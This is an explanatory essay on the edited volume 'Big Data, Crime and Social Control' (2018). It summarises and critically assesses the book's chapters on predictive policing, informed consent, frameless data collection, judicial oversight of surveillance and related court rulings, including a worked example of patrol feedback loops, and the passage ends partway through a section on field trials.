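# "Big Data, Crime and Social Control" (2018), edited by Aleš Završnik

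## The book and its editor's argument

*Big Data, Crime and Social Control* (2018) is a collection of ten chapters on how large-scale data analysis affects policing, criminal courts and everyday supervision. Its editor, Aleš Završnik, is a Slovenian criminologist. When Routledge published the book, he was an associate professor at the University of Ljubljana and a senior research fellow at the law faculty's Institute of Criminology. A later Government of Slovenia profile lists him as the institute's director and a full professor.

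The book grew out of a project called "Law in the age of big data", which Završnik led at the institute from July 2014 to June 2017, according to the University of Ljubljana's *National Research Projects*. Several contributors had been working towards their chapters for two years before the book appeared. The project's final report on COBISS, the Slovenian research database, records a colloquium in August 2015 on whether a computer can adjudicate better than a judge. The Stanford researcher Jure Leskovec lectured there on why judges make mistakes, and the justice minister, a judge, a prosecutor and an attorney joined the discussion, so the project considered the case for the computer early on. The main event was a conference in Ljubljana on 22 and 23 May 2017, with 38 speakers and 120 participants. Završnik, Dean Wilson, Renata Salecl, Mojca Plesničar and Primož Gorkič, five of the book's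 eleven contributors, appear in the conference recordings, VideoLectures' *Big Data* (2017). Wilson's and Salecl's talks have the same titles as their chapters. Pika Šarf (2018), who reviewed the book for a Slovenian criminology journal, calls the book the project's last act.

Routledge issued the book in late 2017 with 2018 on the title page, which is why the British Library dates it 2017 and the criminology catalogue KrimDok dates it 2018. A paperback followed in 2019. The ten chapters fall into five parts:

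- Part I, Introduction: Aleš Završnik on what big data is and why it matters for crime and social control
- Part II, Automated Social Control: Frank Pasquale on privacy and unequal surveillance; Renata Salecl on big data and ignorance; Zoran Kanduč on machines, humans and control
- Part III, Automated Policing: Mark Andrejevic on data collection without limits; Dean Wilson on the futures of predictive policing
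- Part IV, Automated Justice: Završnik again, on algorithmic crime control; Katja Šugman Stubbs and Mojca M. Plesničar on subjectivity in the courtroom
- Part V, Big Data Automation Limitations: Primož Gorkič on judicial oversight of mass data collection; Maruša T. Veber and Maša Kovič Dine on economic cyber espionage

The criminologist Katja Franko wrote the foreword, and the last step of Završnik's opening argument builds on an idea of hers.

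### The two terms in the title

For the book's purposes, big data means very large, varied and fast-growing collections of data, together with the methods used to find patterns in them. The term has no settled definition. In the opening chapter of *Big Data, Crime and Social Control*, Završnik (2017) traces the usual one to business, where it is a list of characteristics beginning with V. The research firm Gartner listed three: volume, velocity (processing in or near real time) and variety (structured records alongside material such as social media posts). IBM added veracity, which refers to how uncertain much of the data is, and longer lists include value and vulnerability. Završnik's epigraph quotes Todd Yellin of Netflix, who called most big data "trash".

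Social control means the formal and informal ways in which a society gets people to keep to its rules. Formal control is exercised by police and criminal courts, and informal control by employers, banks, insurers and shops, among others. *Algoritmično nadzorstvo* (Završnik, 2017), a Slovenian article that covers much of the same ground as the book, gives the fitness bracelet as another example of informal control. The bracelet counts steps, calories and heartbeats and recommends a "suitable" amount of activity. It bases the recommendation on an average taken from a great many people, although only examining the wearer could establish what suits them. Završnik calls this a force of normalisation and counts it as social control, even though no official takes part and the wearer has paid for the bracelet.

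The term is so broad that he can move from counter-terrorism to shopping centres without, in his view, changing the subject. Its breadth also makes it easy to lose track of which kind of control a given piece of evidence concerns.

### From new words to automated decisions

Završnik begins by comparing the vocabulary of criminal law with that of data analysis. In criminal law, the police may not take certain measures against a person until they have grounds to suspect that person of a particular offence, and a court must acquit if reasonable doubt remains. Završnik describes concepts such as "suspect" and "reasonable doubt" as thresholds for state intervention and argues that the language of data analysis has no equivalent. Analysts speak of "sentiment analysis", "opinion mining" and "meaning extraction", and counter-terrorism agencies look for "persons of interest". Citing the surveillance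 scholar David Lyon, he adds that this last phrase covers what someone might become as well as what that person might be now.

He made the contrast more explicit the following year in *A.I. and Criminal Justice* (Završnik, 2018), a set of slides for a Council of Europe meeting on artificial intelligence and judicial systems. The slides contrast "person of interest" with suspect, accused and convicted person, and "escalating behavior" with criminal behaviour. They also contrast "signature strike", a military term for an attack on people whose conduct fits a pattern, with the identified individual.

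These lists show that new terms are in use, but not that they have replaced the old ones. A police officer who wants to arrest someone still needs a suspect in the legal sense, and courts do not convict people merely for being of interest. Završnik's claim that big data "helps to tear down the walls of criminal procedure rules" goes well beyond his examples. It is also stronger than the abstract of his talk at the May conference, *Algorithmic prediction in crime control* (2017), where he wrote only that predictive knowledge "may" undermine the basic principles of procedure. A more modest version of the claim holds, which is that the old terms can stay in the code but govern less of what the state does. Many of the protections of criminal procedure begin with suspicion, and much of what agencies do with data, such as listing people or watching them, happens before anyone is a suspect.

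His next target is the idea that big data yields knowledge without theory. The magazine editor Chris Anderson gave it its best-known form in 2008, when he announced "the end of theory" and declared the scientific method obsolete. From the geographer Rob Kitchin, Završnik takes four premises on which such a view depends:

1. The data capture the whole of the domain under study.
2. Analysts need no theory before they start.
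3. The data speak for themselves, free of human bias or framing.
4. The results hold outside their context, so that anyone who can read the visualisation can interpret them.

Završnik's objection is mostly that people make statistics, for people, and that statistics have always served political ends. On bias, he draws on more technical work by Aylin Caliskan-Islam and two colleagues. They found that software trained on ordinary language absorbs the prejudices in it, and argued that attempts to remove them achieve only "fairness through blindness", because the prejudice returns through proxies (recorded facts that carry information about another trait, as criminal history does about race).

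One can take the objection further than Završnik does by looking at police records. They omit burglaries that nobody reports, so they do not cover the whole domain. Somebody had to decide what counts as an assault rather than a scuffle, and that decision is a kind of unstated theory. A cluster of drug arrests on a map may mark a drug market or only a street where officers look for drugs, and the map alone cannot show which.

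In *Algoritmično nadzorstvo*, Završnik argues that police and ministries want this sort of knowledge because it spares them some awkward questions. If the response to crime depends on how powerful the information system is, nobody has to ask what causes crime, or who gains and who loses from a given way of seeing it. Critical criminologists, who study whose interests criminal law and policing serve, consistently ask the second question.

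The argument's weakness is its choice of opponent, since hardly any working analyst needs all four premises. Završnik himself quotes a more modest definition from Ontario's privacy commissioner, who describes big data as a way to see hidden connections and patterns. A forecasting tool built on incomplete records by people with a theory of burglary might still predict better than a duty sergeant relying on a hunch. Whether it does is an empirical question that refuting Anderson doesn't settle.

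Firms developed big data methods to find "hidden opportunities" and, in the sales phrase Završnik quotes, "to do more with less". He argues that when the methods move into another field, they bring the aims of business and its tolerance for error. A shop loses very little if it sends the wrong advertisement to one customer in five. His example of such a move is hiring by algorithm, where an inaccurate consumer report, fairly harmless in marketing, can mean that a job seeker loses the post or part of the salary. In criminal justice, the same rate of error would affect people's liberty. The term for this problem in the Council of Europe slides is "domain transfer". According to the slides, it is worse in criminal justice than in most fields because criminal justice contains deliberate political choices, such as putting fairness above efficiency, and a tool designed for efficiency does not allow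 for them.

This is the soundest step in the chapter because it does not depend on any particular tool being bad. Readers can ask of every tool which mistakes its designers considered acceptable and who was harmed by them. But the argument shows only a risk, since a court or police force could in principle set its own error tolerance before buying a tool. Business is also not the only influence on big data. A few paragraphs earlier, Završnik cites writers who saw it as a new stage of natural science, and scientists have different habits. The movement of commercial algorithms into public bodies is still under discussion, for example in *Exploring algorithmic governance* (Anastasopoulou, 2025), which relates it to the EU's AI Act.

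Završnik draws a much larger conclusion from big data's business origin. He writes that what may be new about big data is "the exponential acceleration of neoliberalism", by which he means a weaker state and a stronger private sector, growing inequality, more precarious work and a mass of unpaid digital labour. He introduces the claim with a remark by the investor Peter Thiel about old subways and mobile phones. He doesn't measure neoliberalism or compare places or periods with more and less data analysis, so the passage can't show an acceleration, let alone an exponential one. Each of the trends he names has other possible causes, and some of them began before anyone spoke of big data. The claim that the state is weaker is also in tension with the rest of the chapter, where he worries throughout about police and security agencies that can see more and intervene earlier than before. The two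 can be reconciled if the state gives up welfare and keeps surveillance, or buys its surveillance from private firms, but he doesn't make either argument in the passage. It is best read as a statement of his political outlook.

In Završnik's account, prediction leads to pre-emption, which means acting against an expected event before it happens, because a forecast is of little use to an agency that cannot act on it. Criminal law, by contrast, has traditionally responded to acts already committed. Lyon, whom Završnik quotes at length, expects pre-emption to shift attention from the causes of crime to the management of its consequences. Pre-emption also changes what data agencies collect. If any data might turn out to be predictive, agencies collect it first and find a purpose later. This violates the data protection rule that a collector must specify its purpose in advance and take no more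 data than that purpose requires.

Završnik himself gives the best reason to doubt that forecasting crime makes pre-emption inevitable. In *Algoritmično nadzorstvo* he describes police software that predicts which type of offence will occur at a given place in 24 hours' time, but says that someone must still decide whether and how to respond, which the computer cannot calculate. A city could answer a burglary forecast with better locks as easily as with more stops and searches. Prediction does make pre-emption tempting, but the harm depends heavily on which response the police choose. The legal authority he cites is only partly relevant. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice warned that the bulk retention of telephone and internet records could leave people feeling constantly watched, but the case concerned stored data rather than forecasts. The court also struck the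 retention directive down, so the case shows law limiting surveillance as much as it shows law giving way to it.

The last step comes partly from Franko's *Sentencing in the Age of Information* (2005), which described, in Završnik's summary, a shift "from narrative to database". A narrative is an account of what happened and who the defendant is, given by someone who can be questioned about it, while a database holds standard entries. Biometric entries such as fingerprints and DNA acquired special authority because, as Franko put it, people came to believe that "the body does not lie". She was critical of the change, and Završnik thinks criminal justice is "on the brink" of another, from the database to the automated decision. He writes that even databases now seem too static and too dependent on the person who consults them, and that algorithms are expected to turn the stored entries into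 instructions in real time. He calls the end point "complete de-subjectivation", the removal of human judgment from the decision.

The phrase "on the brink" makes this a forecast, and it deserves the scepticism Završnik recommends for other forecasts. When he wrote, the tools courts used gave judges a score and left the ruling to them. His Slovenian article makes the subtler argument that a robot judge reduces the human judge's responsibility even when it serves only as an aid, because part of that responsibility passes to the algorithm's builders and the court administration. He cites surveys in which judges liked such systems for this reason. A judge can therefore sign the order without fully deciding the case. This claim is more plausible than the erasure of subjectivity, though less dramatic, and the change it describes is harder to detect from outside.

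Završnik acknowledges that narrative has its own failings, citing research on mistaken witnesses and false confessions. If stories mislead courts as often as that research suggests, keeping them needs a justification, which Šugman Stubbs and Plesničar try to provide later in the book.

### A pub street and a shopping centre

The chapter's examples are two "living labs", one in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, and the other in Ljubljana. A living lab is a real place that companies, officials and researchers use as a test site, with the people who happen to be there as the subjects. Neither lab is a court or a police station, which affects how well they support the argument.

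The Eindhoven lab occupied Stratumseind, a short street of bars. According to *Stratumseind*, a profile by the Dutch security network Security Delta, the street had fifteen thousand visitors every weekend and eight hundred security incidents a year. The municipality and a national safety institute set up the lab, with the police, pub owners, two universities and firms such as Intel and Atos as partners. An information centre received data from cameras, microphones, the police, brewers, the railways and telephone companies. Engineers worked on software to recognise breaking glass, a stressed voice or a clenched fist in motion. The system was eventually meant to alert the police automatically.

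Završnik is interested in the lab's category of "escalated behaviour", which included yelling, aggression of any kind and signs that a person had lost self-control. Shouting in a street full of bars is not usually a crime, but it was enough to prompt changes to the street lighting meant to calm people down, redirect their attention or make them more aware of themselves. Schuilenburg and Peeters (2018), in *Smart cities and the architecture of security*, studied the same lighting project and saw it as a form of security that uses positive triggers for behaviour, whereas older designs relied on obstacles and defensible space.

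The results were limited. *Home Stretch*, an article in the Eindhoven university magazine Cursor, follows the doctoral researcher Indre Kalinauskaite, who spent several nights a week on the street over two six-month periods. She found that the atmosphere was hard to capture through specific behaviours or visitors' questionnaires. A fixed list of subjective questions about the general mood, filled in by human observers, did work. Their answers agreed with one another and correctly identified about one in the morning as the time of most trouble. In a follow-up experiment, slightly warmer light improved the reported mood, though she conceded that the evidence was not "rock solid". The street's prediction project did no better. It learned to detect fights in progress but never to predict them, partly because too few fights broke out while the engineers were developing it, and a person still had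 to approve any alert.

The failure of the sensors and the success of people with a questionnaire support Završnik's argument against data that "speak for themselves" better than anything he cites for it. But a lighting system with a faint effect on mood is a weak example of a new power over citizens. One can reply that the ambition matters more than the performance, since a later system may work. *Underneath the Promise of Safety and Security in a "Smart City"* (2021), an ethnographic study of the street, takes this view and examines how such technology might produce inequality and discrimination.

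The Ljubljana example is further from crime. BTC City is a shopping and business district with 21 million visitors a year, by the company's count in The Slovenia Times' *BTC City*. According to Završnik, the central goals of its living lab are to make customers spend more, raise retailers' profits and make management more effective. The company's own list of benefits is similar. It includes better operations, new business activities, a more enjoyable shopping experience and sustainable development (BTC, 2018). In at least one installation, the equipment was less sinister than the word "surveillance" suggests. IoT Global Network's *Smart city project in Ljubljana*, a trade report, describes sensors for light, noise, temperature and air pollution. According to Fortune (2019), the site's operator was by then charging companies for access to its digital infrastructure and its "real-time audience",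 but customers had to opt in before an app collected personal data, and the lab anonymised its figures on traffic and pedestrian density at the source.

Završnik concludes from these two cases that big data's capabilities serve "certain privileged social groups", with public safety "a mere side effect". This is a fair but unsurprising conclusion about the shopping centre, which exists to sell things. It is too simple for Eindhoven, because a project can benefit both bar owners and the people who might otherwise be attacked outside the bars. The city wanted visitors to stay longer and spend more, and property on the street to gain value, but it also had a real problem with violence. It also held that the raw data belonged to the public and that companies must publish them.

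Završnik identifies no way in which BTC City bears on criminal procedure. The case involves a retailer that wants to know its customers better, with no suspect, offence or police power. Stratumseind comes closer, because the police were partners and the intervention began well below the level of suspicion, among people who had done nothing unlawful and saw no sign on the street telling them what was going on. It supports the modest version of his first step, that the state can act on people in a space where the rules for suspects do not apply. It does not support the claim that the presumption of innocence or the standard of proof has weakened, since nobody on the street was charged, detained or tried on the basis of a sensor reading. Evidence for that claim would have to come from places where a forecast or a score changed what the police or a court did to a particular person.

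## How personal data is gathered and what the law restrains

Police forecasts and court scores both depend on records. Završnik observes in his opening chapter that many of these records are by-products of routine tasks. For example, a phone reports its location so that the map will work, and a bank logs a payment as it processes it. Six chapters discuss how data is collected, and they give different reasons why so little stops it.

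### Consent without a real choice

According to the abstract of her chapter, *Big data - big ignorance* (2017), the philosopher and sociologist Renata Salecl examines the psychological mechanisms behind people's wish to monitor themselves, how companies exploit that wish, and people's habit of ignoring how easily others can use the data against them. Makers of fitness trackers market them as guides to healthier everyday choices about food, walking and sleep. The trackers help wearers with self-control, but they also give the company a continuous record that it can use for marketing or surveillance.

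A company can collect personal data lawfully by obtaining informed consent, which requires that the user knows what will happen to the data and is free to refuse. According to the Slovenian review of the book, Salecl, who draws on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, doubts that either condition is met. She argues that people agree every day without understanding the purpose or the consequences, and in that sense choose ignorance. But she also warns that circumstances often force a choice that appears free. Lacan's own example of a forced choice was the robber's "your money or your life", where anyone who chooses the money loses both.

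*The consent fallacy*, an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, gives the more everyday example of a bank account, which no law requires but people need to take part in modern society. Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi compare big data with medical research, where informed consent has a longer history, and find three problems. Users get no adequate explanation of what happens to their data, companies reuse it for new purposes, and people who would rather refuse have no meaningful alternative.

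Salecl's two points call for different remedies. If people are ignorant, clearer notices might help. If they have no choice, reading the terms doesn't help them, so skipping them is sensible and hardly needs a psychoanalytic explanation. Lack of choice seems the stronger point for banks and phones, and ignorance for fitness bracelets, which most people could do without. In a later book, *A Passion for Ignorance*, Salecl allows that ignorance can sometimes benefit individuals and society. But where people have no choice, any real limit has to come from rules that apply whether or not they click "agree".

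In the abstract of his chapter, the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale describes the usual debate over privacy and security as one between privacy advocates, who want strong encryption everywhere, and police and military authorities, who want a backdoor that lets them read messages. He adds a third consideration, the wealth of the person under surveillance. His example is international tax evasion, in which rich people benefit from laws and technologies that hide what they own, while most other people have no such cover. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, argues in a report on urban policing and social services for the poor that the more serious abuses are officially approved practices, which authorities inflict unequally on poorer, browner and blacker communities. It adds that nobody in heavily watched districts can buy privacy at any price.

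Tax evasion is a well-chosen case because most of the contributors treat data collection as the danger, while a tax office that cannot see an offshore account needs more data about its owner. The egalitarian data policy that Pasquale wants could mean watching some people more closely. His contrast is less sharp than it was. Tax authorities in many countries have exchanged bank account data automatically since 2017 under an OECD standard, and encryption stopped being a privilege when WhatsApp switched it on for all its users in 2016. But neither change does much to protect the privacy of someone whose welfare office can demand their bank statements.

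Zoran Kanduč treats the same inequality as a matter of class. According to the Slovenian review, he describes new technology as a means of exploiting and oppressing workers, and says capitalist control is becoming more totalitarian as it extends beyond people's behaviour into their inner lives. The language is sweeping, but it covers employees who wear a tracker on their employer's orders and may not want to monitor themselves, a case that Salecl's starting point misses.

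### Framelessness and the panopticon

Media scholar Mark Andrejevic tries to explain why an agency would want data on people it has no interest in in his chapter, *Data collection without limits* (2018). Its abstract describes predictive policing as relying on "the collection of everything about everyone, all the time". He set out the reasoning a year later in an open-access article, *Automating Surveillance*.

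Andrejevic calls this kind of collection frameless. A frame, in his sense, is a decision made in advance about what is relevant. A detective investigating a burglary has one, since she asks about people who were near the house or knew what was in it. Data mining looks for unexpected correlations, so any limit on collection might exclude one that matters. Limits on what kinds of data are collected, and where, also disappear. Devices keep acquiring new sensors, which add biometric data or mood to what they already record. The factory, the school and the prison supervised people within their walls, but a phone goes home with its owner, so the boundary between watched and unwatched places fades.

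To find traits that predict crime, police need data on innocent people too. Suppose they learn that nine burglars in ten bought a torch in the month before the crime. They can't use that finding until they know how many other people bought torches, which requires the shopping records of people who will never burgle anything. The same holds for every other trait that might predict crime. Andrejevic quotes a former chief technical officer of the CIA whose approach was to "collect everything and hold on to it forever", and who credited the idea to Google. According to the Slovenian review, Andrejevic sees the final aim as applying a marketing goal to security. Marketers hope to satisfy a desire before the customer is aware of it, and the police equivalent would be to prevent harm before anyone wants to cause it.

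Andrejevic organises his argument around a contrast with the panopticon, the prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. Its cells surround a central tower, from which an inspector can see every prisoner while staying out of sight. Prisoners never know whether he is looking, so they behave as if he always is. The philosopher Michel Foucault took this as his model of discipline, a form of power that works because people absorb the rules and supervise themselves. Discipline also requires few resources. Real Life's *Outside the tower* (2019), an essay on Andrejevic's article, compares it to a shop camera that deters thieves even if it isn't connected to anything.

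Automated surveillance reverses each part of this design. The tower had to be visible, but sensors can work unnoticed, which may suit the watcher because people who are unaware of them behave normally and so yield better data. Foucault wrote that constant watching was both too much and too little for discipline, which depended on prisoners believing they were watched, whether or not they were. The tower could therefore stand empty, but a predictive system needs constant watching because it has to record what actually happens.

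Andrejevic links the change to the kind of offender the authorities have in mind. Deterrence works on someone who fears being caught, but not on an attacker who expects to die. Surveillance helps against such a person only if the watchers notice in time. Pre-emption therefore replaces deterrence, and where the camera only warned people, the system can send a patrol or, at the extreme, a drone. Fitzgerald's *Death by Data* (2025) still draws on Andrejevic's account of pre-emption to explain how the American drone programme turned past data into decisions about the future. The system can also change people's surroundings, as the lighting on Stratumseind did, without requiring them to absorb any rule.

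"Everything about everyone" was wrong as a description of police work in 2018. Some of the best-known software forecast burglaries from little more than the type, place and time of earlier ones. A visible patrol car in a forecast area also deters people, which is closer to Bentham's tower than to a drone strike. Andrejevic himself says that the new forms of monitoring do not displace the old ones. His account fits intelligence agencies and online advertising better than a local police force, and it explains where the demand for data leads more convincingly than it describes what the police already had.

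The expansion is not inevitable either. Andrejevic cites the sensor-filled district that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs planned for Toronto, but the company abandoned it in 2020. The essay in Real Life goes much further than he does in concluding that disobedience will become impossible. Andrejevic calls total capture of information an impossible goal and sees the danger in institutions that act as if they could reach it.

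His best argument concerns what happens when a prediction fails. In the panopticon, a prisoner who misbehaved showed that discipline had not worked. In a predictive system, a missed attack or a false alarm shows only that the system needed more data, so failure becomes an argument for expanding it. However, some failures occur because plotters are so rare. If 100 people in a city of a million are planning an attack, and a system judges each resident correctly 99 times in 100, it will flag 99 of the plotters along with about 10,000 innocent people. More data might improve the system's accuracy, but the improvement would have to be enormous before most of the people flagged were guilty.

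This argument should also worry critics of biased algorithms, including some in the book. Anyone who objects that police records are incomplete gives the police a reason to install more cameras. Andrejevic responds by rejecting completeness as a condition of good judgment. People always judge from a limited point of view, and he thinks these limits help make judgment possible. That position is defensible in philosophy, but a court or a parliament still has to decide which data the police may have.

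### Two conceptions of privacy

Law can set limits that data mining lacks, such as the purpose rule in data protection or a warrant, which can confine a search to a place, a person or a period. Primož Gorkič compares when European and American courts require a judge to oversee data collection. The abstract of his conference talk, *Judicial oversight of (mass) collecting and processing of personal data* (VideoLectures, 2017), closely matches his chapter's abstract and traces the differences to two ideas of what privacy is.

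American courts ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Gorkič, borrowing from the legal scholar Daniel Solove, says this treats privacy as secrecy, so information shared with a company is no longer private. The US Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), when it allowed police without a warrant to record the numbers a suspect dialled, because he had already conveyed them to the telephone company. European courts, though not uniformly, treat privacy as part of a person's dignity and personality, so people do not lose it by making a call. Gorkič concludes that legal systems that take the European view are generally more willing to require a judge's approval.

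The Slovenian review reports that he finds a clear case for judicial oversight where the content of private communications is concerned. Courts disagree about traffic data (the record of who contacted whom, when and from where) and about DNA. Two well-known rulings illustrate the disagreement over DNA. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ruled against the indefinite storage of unconvicted people's DNA profiles. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the US Supreme Court let police take DNA from people arrested for serious offences, much as they take fingerprints. The comparison is imperfect because the Strasbourg case concerned how long the police kept the profiles, while the American case concerned whether they could take a sample at all.

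American law on location data changed within months of the book's publication. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search, and so generally need a warrant, when they obtain a phone's past locations from the network operator. The law firm Wiley explains in *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026) that the ruling covered as little as seven days of records, and that the court relied on how much such records reveal and how hard it is to live without a phone. The second reason resembles Salecl's forced choice. If people cannot reasonably do without a phone, using one is weak evidence that they agreed to let the state track them.

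The court went further on 29 June 2026. The facts, as the syllabus to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) sets them out, could serve as an illustration for Andrejevic's chapter. A man robbed a credit union in Virginia in May 2019, and witnesses and cameras told the police little except that he had seemed to be talking on a phone. Officers obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the building. It worked in three steps:

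1. Google gave the police anonymised locations for all those phones, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
2. The officers shortened the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the circle.
3. The officers shortened the list again, and Google named the last three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

Geofence warrants reverse the usual logic of an investigation, which starts with a suspect and looks for data, as Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. A federal appeals court panel had found no search, because Chatrie had "voluntarily exposed" two hours of locations to Google. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States*. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026)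 contrasts the few hours at issue in this case with the days or months in *Carpenter*. The protection applies even when police demand the data "from a third-party tech company", according to the opinion as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

These rulings weaken Gorkič's explanation. The Supreme Court kept the reasonable expectation of privacy and still extended the warrant requirement to data that users had shared with a company, so the American idea is more flexible than his contrast suggests. But the victory for privacy is partial. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the majority left lower courts to decide whether this warrant rested on probable cause and was specific enough. The trial court had already found it plainly unconstitutional but admitted the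 evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. The case also concerned data that police demand, and did not settle how the law treats location records that an agency buys from a data broker.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down the data retention directive in 2014, but several member states kept their own retention laws. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court ruled that states could not make operators store everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. It allowed an exception for serious threats to national security in 2020, and another in 2024 for IP addresses under strict conditions, even where the offence was only copyright infringement. Also in 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Slovenia in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* over the general retention of telephone data, which prosecutors had used against a former judge.

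The European Court of Human Rights has been more permissive about bulk interception, the large-scale collection of communications without individual suspects, than a theory of privacy as dignity might suggest. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), its Grand Chamber held that the United Kingdom's system breached the right to private life, but accepted that states may intercept in bulk if safeguards cover every stage. An independent body, which need not be a court, must authorise the operation. The judgment also records the opinion of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, that the main interference occurs when agencies open or process the stored data. Andrejevic would place the problem earlier, when the data is first stored.

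Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have found it easier to regulate what happens to data after it is collected. White (2019), in *Case Comment*, discusses the Strasbourg judgment on John Catt, an elderly protester with no history of violence, whose political views the British police had entered in a database on "domestic extremism". The judges unanimously found a violation because the police had kept the information, but they accepted that collecting it had been justified. In *Chatrie*, Google had been recording the phone's position about every two minutes since long before the credit union was robbed, and the ruling does not require it to stop. The EU's retention cases come closest to limiting the stored data itself, but they restrict what states may order companies to keep and do not cover everything a company keeps for its own business.

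The law can authorise and even require mass data collection, as well as limit it. *Mass Data Surveillance and Predictive Policing*, a book on the EU's rules, examines the bulk processing of telecommunications, air travel and financial records to predict and prevent crime. EU law requires airlines to pass on passenger records and banks to look for suspicious payments.

Maruša T. Veber and Maša Kovič Dine's chapter, as the Slovenian review describes it, is about economic cyber espionage, in which states steal commercially valuable data on a large scale for economic and political advantage. They argue that it differs fundamentally from other spying, a view that could eventually lead states to adopt a binding ban. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a guide from a NATO-accredited research centre, international law does not generally prohibit cyber espionage, although the target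 state's own law usually does. DIIS's *Cyber espionage*, a Danish report, adds that spying states must still respect the general principles of international law, but that nobody has clearly defined those principles for cyberspace. The chapter fits the book only loosely, because a government that steals a foreign company's designs is not trying to make anyone follow a society's rules.

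## Predicting crime and judging offenders

Police forces use stored records to decide where to send patrols on a given night, while courts use them to help predict whether a particular defendant will offend again or miss a hearing.

### Boxes on a map

Predictive policing uses data analysis to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, and directs police accordingly. Most research concerns forecasts of places. PredPol, the best-known program, used the type, place and time of recorded crimes to produce a map with boxes about 150 metres wide, which officers visited between calls.

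Its model came from seismology. An earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks nearby, and burglars often return to a street they have just burgled. The program therefore estimated an expected rate of crime for each box at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the usual rate for the box, and the sum adds extra risk for each crime recorded there at an earlier time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the speed at which the extra risk fades. The program ranked the boxes by their total rate and put the highest-ranked ones on the map for the next shift.

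Marciniak explains in *Infrastructure shortcuts* that predictive policing grew out of hotspot mapping and academic research on where crime concentrates, not out of private firms. This research included an early experiment on repeat burglaries in Manchester. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, compared offenders to foragers who keep to familiar areas. The software has no information about the offenders themselves, so it uses recorded crime as a proxy for their habits.

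### Wilson's case against the forecasts

Dean Wilson, a criminologist at the University of Sussex, doubts that predictive policing is as new as its sellers claim. In the abstract of his chapter, *Algorithmic Patrol* (2017), he places it in the longer history of police computing. In an article, *Predictive Policing Management* (2019), he traces the belief that technology can make policing efficient back to the United States in the 1920s. In *Policing* (2025), he recalls that patrol cars and two-way radios in the 1930s and computerised command systems in the 1960s came with similar promises, which failed for social, political and technical reasons.

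The promise appealed to more police forces after the financial crisis of 2008, when their budgets shrank. Vendors told them that they could do "more with less", a phrase Završnik also found in the marketing of big data generally. According to Wilson's abstract, vendors also presented the software as a way to avoid "costly" measures such as community engagement. This explains why forces bought the software, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to, since a force that has lost a tenth of its officers has good reason to look for help in deciding where to send the rest.

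Wilson also sees an affinity between predictive policing and theories that treat crime as opportunity. Rational choice theory holds that offenders weigh effort and risk against reward. Routine activities theory holds that a crime occurs when a willing offender meets a suitable, unguarded target. Neither theory explains why the offender was willing, and Wilson objects that such theories favour "asocial technical solutions". Both theories also support better locks and lighting, but predictive policing adopted the part that police could carry out with their existing patrol cars. Marciniak describes a rival method, risk terrain modelling, that tries to change the surroundings.

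His most serious charge is that discriminatory policing may get worse while staying hidden "beneath the sheen of algorithmic calculation". Police records partly reflect where officers look, so a forecast that sends them back to the same places creates a feedback loop by shaping the records used for the next forecast.

Suppose districts A and B each have 10 crimes a day, but past records show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Police send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and they record only the crimes that happen where they patrol. After ten days, the records show 160 crimes in A and still 40 in B, so A appears to have four times as much crime even though both districts had the same number of crimes each day. A forecast that A would have more crime would also appear correct every day when checked against these records, because police recorded no new crimes in B.

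The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few changes to the example show:

| Where patrols go | Which crimes police record | A and B after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| All to the higher record | Only those in the patrolled district | 160 and 40 |
| Split in proportion to records | A share equal to each district's share of patrols | 120 and 80 |
| All to the higher record | All in the patrolled district, half in the other | 160 and 90 |
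| All to the higher record | All in both, because victims report them | 160 and 140 |

In the second case the old error persists without growing. In the last case the records slowly become more accurate. The example also assumes that patrols deter nobody. If patrols did deter crime, A would have fewer recorded crimes than B when victims report everything, and the patrols would eventually move.

The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that nobody reports, such as drug possession, and weakest for burglary and car theft, which victims often report to claim insurance. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the loop for drug offences by running PredPol's published algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. In their simulation, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimates from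 survey data put drug use at similar levels in both groups. PredPol said that it did not forecast drug offences.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham and two colleagues compared real arrests in Los Angeles on days when officers used the software's maps with those on days when they used maps by police analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the arrests. But the analysts also worked from police records, so the comparison could not reveal a bias that both kinds of map shared. Some developers have tried to weaken the feedback loop by sending a few patrols to randomly chosen places, which gives the police some information about areas they would otherwise neglect.

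### What the field trials found

In the abstract of a talk, Wilson warns that traditional police research can be limited to evaluation and organisational accountability. The warning is fair, since a patrol scheme could reduce burglary and still be unjust. But the sellers claimed to reduce crime, and a trial can test that.

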